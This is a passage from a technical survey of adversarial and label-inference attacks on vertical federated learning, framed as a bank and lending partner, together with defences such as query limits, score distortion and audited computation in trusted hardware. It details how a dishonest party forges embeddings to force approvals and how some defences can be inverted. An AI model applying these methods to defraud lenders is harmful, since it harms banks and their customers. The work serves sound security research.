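where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the company's numbers and $b$ is the bank's. Suppose that customers with a high $a_2$ usually have a high $b$ too, so that $b$ is about $1.5a_2$ on average. A surrogate that never sees $b$ will learn something like

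$$z_s = 1.5a_1 - 2a_2 + 2(1.5a_2) = 1.5a_1 + a_2.$$

This is a sensible rule for honest records, because a high company number suggests a good record at the bank. But if the company raises its number artificially, the bank's number stays the same and approval becomes less likely. Queries to the real model avoid this error because they show what happens when only the company's number changes.

The attacker also can't use the surrogate to tell how strong the perturbation has to be. Sending (0.5, −0.4) is enough if the bank's number is −0.6 but not if it is −0.9, and the surrogate gives both applicants the same score. Qiu and colleagues describe this as the challenge of transfer in VFL, because the attacker cannot check whether its embedding will overcome the other parties' features. They therefore make the embedding indicate the target class as strongly as possible.

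### An attack with labels for 1% of the samples

In Qiu and colleagues' surrogate attack, the attacker sees no probabilities but has the true labels of 1% of the training samples. For CIFAR-10, this is 500 images, or 50 per class.

1. During training, it adds the same noise vector to its embeddings of the labelled samples from the target class.
2. It trains a small surrogate that predicts the label from the attacker's embedding alone. To make the most of its few labels, it uses mix-up, which blends two samples and their labels. For example, 70% of an airplane and 30% of an automobile become one sample with the label in the same proportions.
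3. It picks a sample that the surrogate confidently assigns to the target class, and adds the noise vector to that sample's embedding.
4. It adjusts the result by gradient descent on the surrogate until the loss for the target class is below a chosen limit.

The surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the class the real model currently assigns, so the attacker needs only one embedding per target class. For CIFAR-10 that is ten embeddings, compared with 90 for the query-based version.

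The ASR was lower than when the attacker saw probabilities, but the attack remained strong when the attacker held more than 50% of the features, or more than 30% in two-class tasks. An attacker who saw probabilities and interfered with training reached nearly 90% on a two-class task with only 10% of the features. Probabilities therefore seem to help most when the attacker holds few features. Qiu and colleagues attribute the lower ASR without probabilities to information missing from the surrogate and to embeddings that overfit it.

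The comparison doesn't isolate how much the probabilities help the attack, because the two versions also start from different embeddings, and only the query-based version prepares for a particular source class. The surrogate version also doesn't show what an attacker could do after behaving honestly throughout training.

### Getting labels from training

Assuming that a party without labels can get 1% of them may be generous, but some attacks need fewer. *KDk* (2024), a paper on protecting labels in VFL, describes an earlier attack that used the labels of only 0.08% of the training samples, which would be 40 images in a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. The attacker added a classification layer to its bottom model, trained it on those labels, and used it to predict the rest.

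In some systems the attacker needs no labels to begin with. *LEA* (2026), a study of label inference, explains that a party can recover labels with up to 100% accuracy if the top model is a fixed function such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the server adds up the parties' embeddings and applies softmax. The gradient of the cross-entropy that each party receives for a sample is then

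$$\nabla_{h_m} \ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = p - y,$$

where $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If the probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and class 2 is the true one, the party receives (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). The only negative entry identifies the label. Adding 1 to it gives 0.3, so the party also recovers the whole probability vector, even if the server never returns probabilities at prediction time. A top model with trainable layers does not reveal the label so directly.

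Huang and colleagues use labels inferred in roughly this way to build an untargeted attack. The attacker trains a two-layer surrogate on 10% of the training labels, then uses the surrogate to find one fixed change to its own features and another to its own bottom model.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.97% | 54.22% |
| Credit card fraud | 97.97% | 48.64% |
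| Medical images | 97.26% | 61.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.99% | 34.67% |

The average loss was 34.49 percentage points. The attack worked best when the surrogate had as many layers as the real top model, although the attacker doesn't need to know that number.

The two-class results show that the attack is imprecise. It lowers accuracy on credit card fraud to 49%, whereas reversing every decision would lower it to about 2%. The fixed change may push most samples toward the same class, which would be correct about half the time if the test set is balanced. This would badly damage the bank's service, but it wouldn't let an attacker choose the outcome for a given customer.

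### Labelled data from somewhere else

PGAC, the attack in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, needs neither queries nor labels from the training data. The attacker instead has labelled images from another domain, such as product photographs when the federation uses webcam pictures. These images must cover all the federation's classes and may include others, but the attacker must know that its target class is one of the federation's. The attacker also keeps the gradients it received during training.

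The attacker first trains its encoder so that a second network can't easily predict which domain an embedding came from. A surrogate trained on the labelled images can then also classify the federation's images. The attacker gives less weight to classes that seem to be missing from the federation, and trains the surrogate to produce gradients similar to the saved ones.

The attacker then simulates the other party's input, which it cannot see, by taking its labelled images and emphasising the regions that matter most for classification. It searches for a perturbation that produces the target label despite these simulated inputs, much as Pang and colleagues search for dominating inputs.

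*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts PGAC to graphs, where each party holds some attributes of the same nodes and some of the links between them. The adapted attack, SGAC, has corresponding requirements, namely a labelled graph from another domain and the saved training gradients. SGAC alters the embedding, whereas PGAC alters the image features.

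The table compares both attacks with a benchmark that uses real training labels and the other party's real test data, and with Qiu and colleagues' surrogate method, limited to labels from another domain. Each of the two parties holds about half the features.

| Dataset | Classes | PGAC or SGAC | Real data | Qiu and colleagues, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 (images) | 10 | 95.60% | 99.85% | 65.60% |
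| ImageNet-Caltech (images) | 84 | 93.83% | 97.73% | 68.05% |
| DomainNet (images) | 40 | 89.44% | 92.85% | 61.89% |
| Ali-CVR (shopping graph) | 10 | 85.60% | 97.83% | 55.18% |
| Computer-science citations (graph) | 25 | 80.83% | 91.74% | 52.05% |
| MAG (academic graph) | 10 | 83.55% | 94.57% | 58.71% |

The benchmark doesn't query the server either, so the two attacks fall short of it because they use data from another domain, not because they have no loss values. The gap is three to four percentage points for images and 11 to 12 for graphs.

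Simulating the other party with stand-in images raised the attack success rate (ASR) on Office-31 from 83.77% to 95.60%, even though the surrogate agreed with the real model on 91.84% of samples either way. Qiu and colleagues' adapted surrogate agreed with the real model on only 44.13% of samples but still reached an ASR of 65.60%. Agreement between the two models is therefore a poor predictor of whether a perturbation will transfer.

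Some of PGAC's results are surprisingly good. In one test on Office-31, the party with the labels kept half of each image and the attacker shared the rest with up to 32 other parties. With 1.51% of the features, or three or four columns of an image 224 pixels wide, the attacker still had an ASR of 85.18%. The surrogate agreed with the real model on 82.12% of samples, and the real model was right on 91.86%. The surrogate was therefore right on at least about 74%, which is hard to believe if its input was only those few columns. Qiu and colleagues' attacks, by contrast, depended heavily on the attacker's feature share.

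PGAC's default of 100 labelled images per class is also puzzling, because Office-31 averages 50 images per class in each domain (4,652 images across 31 classes and three domains). The results for very small feature shares in particular need replication before anyone relies on them.

### Combining a surrogate with a few queries

NA2, a 2024 attack on federated learning on graphs, combines a surrogate with a limited number of queries. The dishonest party first alters its own training data to increase its contribution to the model. It then trains the surrogate, called a shadow model, on the altered data to simulate the server's behaviour.

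A surrogate could save many queries because it supplies the gradient, leaving the attacker only to check the result. The loop in the loan example took 11 queries, eight of them to estimate slopes, so a surrogate with accurate slopes would reduce the total to three. A surrogate could also reduce an attack that takes 256 queries over five updates to six queries. These figures are the best case. If the surrogate has some signs wrong, the attacker needs extra queries to find and correct them.

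Liu, Jiang and colleagues say that NA2 depends on labelled data from the training domain. When they gave it labels from another domain, its ASR was between 37% and 48% on the three graph datasets. The test withheld data that NA2 was designed to use, so it provides little evidence of how well the original attack works.

### If the server stops returning probabilities

Attacks that estimate gradients from the server's responses fail if it stops returning probabilities. The outsider in Yao and colleagues' attack is affected most. It can no longer measure how well its attack works on different connections, so it can't learn which ones to alter. It also has no bottom model to build a surrogate from, and no gradients unless it was already intercepting messages during training.

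Hiding probabilities hinders a dishonest party less, because it keeps its bottom model and any gradients it saved. The bank cannot take those gradients back if it starts hiding probabilities only after the model is in use. If the financial company holds half of the features, or a third in a two-class task such as loan approval, the bank should assume the company can still attack successfully. Hiding probabilities probably helps more against a party with a small share of the features, although PGAC's results suggest otherwise.

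Returning only the predicted label is not a complete solution either, since Tan and colleagues report a targeted attack that needs no probabilities.

The attacker can no longer adjust its perturbation to a particular applicant and stop as soon as the decision changes. Like a reusable embedding, the perturbation often has to be larger than that applicant requires, so a server that inspects embeddings is more likely to detect it.

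## Defences and what they cost

A loss-only attack has to submit several versions of an embedding, get back useful loss values, and then get a false embedding into the final prediction. The federation's operator can interfere with any of these steps. Researchers have tested a few defences in VFL itself and many more on central image classifiers.

### Refusing a second embedding

The defence with the least overhead is for the server to accept only one embedding per party for each sample and to resend its stored answer if a message gets lost. An attacker then cannot compare two embeddings for the same sample, so an attack that repeatedly queries a single sample fails at its first step.

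Fu and colleagues mention detectors for central models that look for attacks in the history of past queries. Such a detector has to recognise that two slightly different pictures are versions of the same one. In VFL this is much easier, because every query carries the sample's identifier and the server can simply count. The bottom model is also fixed after training, so an unchanged record normally produces the same embedding every time. If two different embeddings arrive for one applicant on the same day, either the record has changed or someone has tampered with it. (A party that adds random noise for privacy would be an exception.)

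The limit makes the system somewhat less flexible. A financial company that finds a mistake in its records needs a way to correct its embedding, and a dishonest company could abuse that correction process. The limit also does not protect against replay attacks or attacks based on a surrogate model.

### Hiding or distorting the scores

If the server returns only the predicted label, the attacker can no longer compute a loss. Attacks that need no scores remain possible, but Dashtbani and colleagues note that label-only attacks on central models take thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks take dozens. This defence also withholds the probability from parties with a legitimate use for it, such as a second lender that uses it to set its interest rate.

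Three methods from 2026 still return scores but are designed to make them useless to an attacker. They leave the predicted label unchanged and require no retraining. Their inventors also tested them against attackers who adapt to the defence. An earlier method, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), had failed such a test. AAA bends the reported loss into a wave, so that in places it rises while the true loss falls. Dashtbani and colleagues got around this by reversing the search direction whenever progress stalled, which raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%.

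**Dashed Line Defense.** This method, by Fu and colleagues, alters the gap in raw score between the predicted label and the runner-up, which an untargeted attacker tries to bring below zero. It divides the possible gaps into intervals of length $\tau$, and each interval into narrow strips. In every second strip the reported gap moves in the same direction as the true one, and in the strips between it moves the opposite way. If $u$ is the distance of the true gap from the start of its interval, the server reports the start of the interval plus

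$$h\tau + (1-h)\,u \quad\text{(direct strip)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad h\tau - h\,u \quad\text{(reversed strip)}.$$

With $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, as in the paper's main experiments, some values in the first interval are:

| True gap | Strip | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | direct | 3.90 |
| 2.8 | reversed | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | direct | 3.20 |
| 1.4 | reversed | 1.38 |

An attacker who moves from 3.0 to 2.8 sees a large improvement and keeps the change. The attacker then rejects the better candidates at 2.0 and 1.4 because both seem worse than 0.96.

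Fu and colleagues tested the defence on three ImageNet classifiers with four variants of Square Attack. The ordinary attack reduced the undefended models' accuracy to between 1.6% and 15.1%. With the defence, accuracy stayed between 61% and 81% even under the most damaging variant, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a trap. However, that variant is weak even against undefended models, whose accuracy stayed between 58% and 78%, so the defended models' high accuracy is poor evidence of protection against a better adaptive attack.

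Such an attack could use the formulas. In the first interval, the reported gap is always below 1.8 for reversed strips and above 1.8 for direct strips. An attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can therefore tell which formula the server used and solve it for the true gap. For a reported gap of 0.96, this gives $(1.8 - 0.96)/0.3 = 2.8$. The same method works in every interval and takes no extra queries, provided the scores have enough decimal places. None of the four variants uses this method.

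In Random Logit Scaling, Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the raw scores by a random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the probabilities change from query to query. In the loan example, the original logit is −0.7, which gives a probability of 0.332 for "approve". The server reports 0.413 if $m$ is 0.5 and 0.029 if $m$ is 5. The attacker's first update raises the true probability to 0.430, but with an $m$ of 5 the server reports only 0.196, so a better embedding can look much worse than the original.

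With $m$ between 0.5 and 1,000, the defence cut the ASR of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 100% to 43%. It was less effective against NES, the method Yao and colleagues use in VFL, cutting its ASR from 99% to 73%. An attacker can also submit the same input repeatedly and average the answers. Square Attack then succeeded on 43% to 55% of images with 10 queries per input, depending on the range of $m$, and on 62% to 76% with 25 to 100 queries.

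The attacker may not need to average when there are three or more classes. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, the gaps from the first class to the other two are 1 and 2. Multiplying the scores by 5 changes the gaps to 5 and 10, but their ratio is still one half. An attacker could minimise this ratio instead of the loss, as long as the server reports enough decimals. With two classes there is only one gap, so there is no ratio to minimise. The defence may therefore suit loan approval better than image classification.

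A bank would have to accept that recipients of its risk scores might see 0.413 one moment and 0.029 the next for the same applicant. Dashtbani and colleagues found that calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

**Gradient Confusion Defense.** Javeri and colleagues choose the false scores deliberately. For each query, the server computes how the true loss $L$ depends on the input. It then looks for a probability vector $\tilde p$ close to the true $p$ whose loss $\tilde L$ would lead the attacker in a different direction:

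$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \nabla L \cdot \nabla \tilde L \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le \xi.$$

The parameter $\xi$ limits the total change in the probabilities. An exact solution is impractical, so the server uses an approximation and corrects the result if the top label has changed.

On CIFAR-10, the average angle between the true and apparent gradients was about 25° to 28°. For a small step in a random direction, the chance that the true and apparent losses change in opposite directions is this angle divided by 180°. At 27°, an attacker using random search would misjudge about 15% of its candidates, which should slow the search without making it hopeless. The measured effect was larger, with Square Attack's success rate falling from 99% to 31% at a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

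The table compares results for Square Attack. The models and query limits differ, so the rows don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Model and data | ASR, no defence | ASR, ordinary attack | ASR, best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 43.1% | 75.7% |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

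In the last row, the "adaptive" attacks, which Javeri and colleagues borrowed from work on other defences, did worse than the ordinary one. One of them averages the answers to repeated queries, which only wastes queries here because this defence gives the same answer each time. No one has yet tried an attack designed for this defence, so the 30.1% is not a worst case.

Gradient confusion adds about 15% to the time per prediction and distorts the scores more than the other defences do. The average total change in the scores was 0.58, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from one class to another, compared with 0.33 for random scaling.

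All these experiments use centralized image classifiers, and none of the three methods has been tested in VFL. The first two should be easy to add to a federation because they need only the top model's raw scores. Gradient confusion also needs the gradients of those scores with respect to whatever the attacker changes. A server that runs the top model can compute these gradients for an altered embedding, but for altered raw features it would also need the attacker's bottom model.

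### Making the top model harder to mislead

Researchers have done some tests of defences inside the model in VFL. Qiu and colleagues tried layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation. On the bankruptcy data, it reduced the ASR from over 99% to 30% when the attacker held 10% of the features. The attack remained effective when the attacker held more than 50%.

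Qiu and colleagues attribute the success to normalisation keeping the attacker from approximating gradients. This can happen with very short embeddings. The financial company's embedding (0.2, −0.1) becomes (1, −1), and so does (0.21, −0.1), so the test step doesn't change the output and the estimated slope is zero. With 16 numbers, though, normalisation only removes the effect of adding the same amount to every number or multiplying them all by the same positive factor. The attacker can still measure the effect of other changes.

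Normalisation probably also helps by limiting the size of the attacker's embedding, since the generation attack has no perturbation budget. If the server normalises each party's embedding separately, an embedding of 16 numbers always has a Euclidean length of 4, whatever the attacker sends. A party with important features still has plenty of influence, which fits the result above 50%.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get around normalisation by transferring a perturbation from another model or searching by trial and error without gradients. They also warn that a defence against the search may not stop an attacker who interfered with training.

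They also tested dropout. High rates stopped the generation attack on image data, but largely because the top model's predictions were by then close to random. They call the loss of accuracy unacceptable, since parties form a federation to get better predictions.

Yao and colleagues tested dropout, randomised smoothing and an autoencoder. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input and combines the model's answers over many draws. This may do little against NES, which also averages over random changes. The autoencoder is a network that compresses an embedding and then rebuilds it. If it was trained on honest embeddings, the rebuilt version should resemble them more closely and lose part of the perturbation. The autoencoder cut the ASR of the untargeted attack by 35% to 72%. Rebuilding can also distort the embedding of an honest customer with an unusual record.

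A bank could instead send doubtful approvals to a loan officer. In the linear loan example, a perturbation of at most 0.3 per number can raise the logit by at most 1.05, so any application with a logit above 1.05 would have been approved without the attack. The manipulated application had a logit of 0.35, so a loan officer would review it, along with every honest application with a logit between 0 and 1.05. The guarantee holds only if the attacker stays within the 0.3 limit, and the bank can't verify this without knowing the honest embedding.

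### Recomputing a party's work

Inspecting embeddings for anything unusual doesn't work well against a careful attacker. Huang and colleagues tested three existing detectors, all built for attacks on training, against their own surrogate-based attack, which is designed to keep false embeddings close to honest ones. They tampered with half of the predictions, so alarms raised at random would be correct half the time. The detectors caught only 29% of the false embeddings on average, and 53% of their alarms were correct.

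Huang and colleagues therefore propose VeFIA, which checks the computation rather than how the result looks. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

1. Before the parties match their customers, the protected area on the financial company's machine computes a hash of the company's records. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. After training, once the bank has checked the model's accuracy, the protected area also stores a hash of the bottom model.
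2. For each batch of predictions, the bank secretly chooses a random sample of customers and sends their identifiers to the protected area.
3. The company computes all the embeddings as usual. Meanwhile the protected area checks the hashes and runs the first layers of the bottom model for the chosen customers. The coordinator runs the remaining layers, because the protected area is slow.
4. The bank compares the two sets of results. If they differ, it can stop the service and reclaim its fees.

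The company doesn't know which customers the bank has chosen, so it cannot behave honestly only for those. If it tampers with $k$ of $N$ predictions and the bank audits $n$, the probability of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n} \;\approx\; 1 - (1-W)^k,$$

where $W = n/N$ is the audited share. The fraction is the probability that all $n$ audited predictions come from the honest ones. If the bank audits 34.4% of a large batch, it catches a single false prediction 34.4% of the time and at least one of ten about 98.5% of the time.

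Huang and colleagues set $W$ so that the audit finishes at the same time as the ordinary computation. The table shows how many tampered predictions give the bank a 99.99% chance of catching the company.

| Dataset | Predictions | Audited share | Tampered share, experiment | Tampered share, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 21,969 | 34.4% | 0.10% | 0.11% |
| Credit card fraud | 170,589 | 39.6% | 0.0104% | 0.0112% |
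| Medical images | 17,687 | 0.42% | 10.40% | 11.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 0.35% | 11.21% | 16.15% |

The paper's headline threshold of 5.4% is the average of four experimental thresholds, which are far lower than that for tables and about twice as high for images. The experimental values are also too optimistic. With random sampling the formula is exact, and at 11.21% on CIFAR-10 it gives a detection probability of about 99.8%, not 99.99%. Distinguishing these two probabilities by experiment takes many thousands of trials. The thresholds from the formula average 7.0%.

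Auditing should be especially effective against an attack guided by loss values, because every test query contains a false embedding. An attack that takes 256 queries sends 255 false embeddings. If the bank audits each one with a probability of 34.4%, it is practically certain to catch the attacker. Even at the 0.35% audit rate in the CIFAR-10 experiment, it would do so 59% of the time. If the attacker used 600 queries to prepare a reusable embedding, the chance of detection would rise to 88%. Huang and colleagues tested VeFIA only on their own attack, which makes no queries.

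The added delay was negligible, and accuracy fell by 0.51 percentage points on average. This drop comes from a change to training that makes it harder for the coordinator to reconstruct the company's data from the intermediate results. The company also needs suitable hardware and must give the coordinator the deeper layers of its bottom model. Small rounding differences between the two processors could cause false alarms, but none occurred in the tests.

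### False records, intercepted messages and a single fraud

VeFIA verifies that the company applied the agreed model to the stored record, but not that the record is true. If the company falsifies a customer's holdings before the first hash, the resulting false embedding will pass the audit. Huang and colleagues argue that the company doesn't yet know which customers the federation will use for training, so large-scale falsification could damage the model and lead the bank to refuse the partnership. This is a good argument against widespread falsification, but a few false records would hardly affect accuracy. In a live system, new customers' records also arrive after the original hash, so the system has to hash them later, when the company may already know who has applied for a loan.

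VeFIA's threat model does not cover an outsider who rewrites messages. The audit could still reveal the change, because the embedding that reaches the bank would differ from the recomputed one. But the bank would then blame the honest financial company. A better defence is message authentication, in which each party attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. To stop an attacker from reusing an old message, the code must also cover the customer's identifier and a counter. Authentication would stop Yao and colleagues' attacker unless it stole the key, but it would not stop a dishonest party, which has its own key.

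Sampling is weakest against a single high-value fraud. A company that changes one embedding, prepared without queries, escapes the audit about 60% to 66% of the time on tabular data and more than 99% of the time on images. A single large loan might justify that risk. Auditing everything would remedy this, but at the measured speeds it would take roughly three times as long as ordinary prediction for the bank marketing data and almost 300 times as long for CIFAR-10. That delay may be too long for card payments at a busy hour, but a lender with 100 applications a day could easily audit them all, or at least every large loan.

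The coordinator must also be honest. If it colludes with the company, it can falsify the results the bank uses for comparison. Huang and colleagues leave this case out and suggest using several independent auditors.

### Replacing or excluding a party

Even when the bank knows that something is wrong, it may not know who is responsible. Qiu and colleagues compare this to the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. By a classic result, agreement despite $m$ traitors requires more than $3m$ generals, so one traitor requires at least four. VFL is harder in one respect, because the parties are not reporting on the same thing. A customer can have valuable shares and a poor repayment history, so a disagreement between the two embeddings doesn't prove that either is false. With two parties, the bank can't tell from a wrong prediction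 which one cheated. Auditing each party's computation avoids this difficulty.

Qiu and colleagues suggest fixing a centre for each class during training and rejecting embeddings that lie too far from it. This might catch an extreme embedding from the generation attack, but it would probably miss a replay attack because the replayed embedding comes from a real customer in the target class.

A server can also try to replace a suspect embedding with an estimate based on the others. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) do this in *CoPur*, a defence for groups of sensors. They prove that it can recover the honest embeddings if only a small fraction of the parties is corrupt and the embeddings overlap enough in content. Neighbouring sensors may well meet these conditions, but in a federation of two companies, one corrupt company is half of the parties. An embedding estimated entirely from the bank's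 data also contains nothing that the bank didn't already have, so the replacement removes the benefit of the partnership along with the attack.

Excluding the party altogether has the same drawback, and the top model would still need a full set of embeddings. The bank could replace the missing ones with zeros, but in the loan example the logit would then be twice the bank's own number. If the bank sends −0.1 for an applicant, the loan would be refused, even if an honest report of valuable shares would have secured it. A larger network may respond unpredictably to zeros if it wasn't trained on them.

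Training a new model without the suspect partner takes time, and until it is ready the bank has no joint predictions. The bank can prepare by training a reserve model on its own features alone. It can then suspend the partner on suspicion without halting its lending, though the reserve model will be less accurate if the partner's data was useful.
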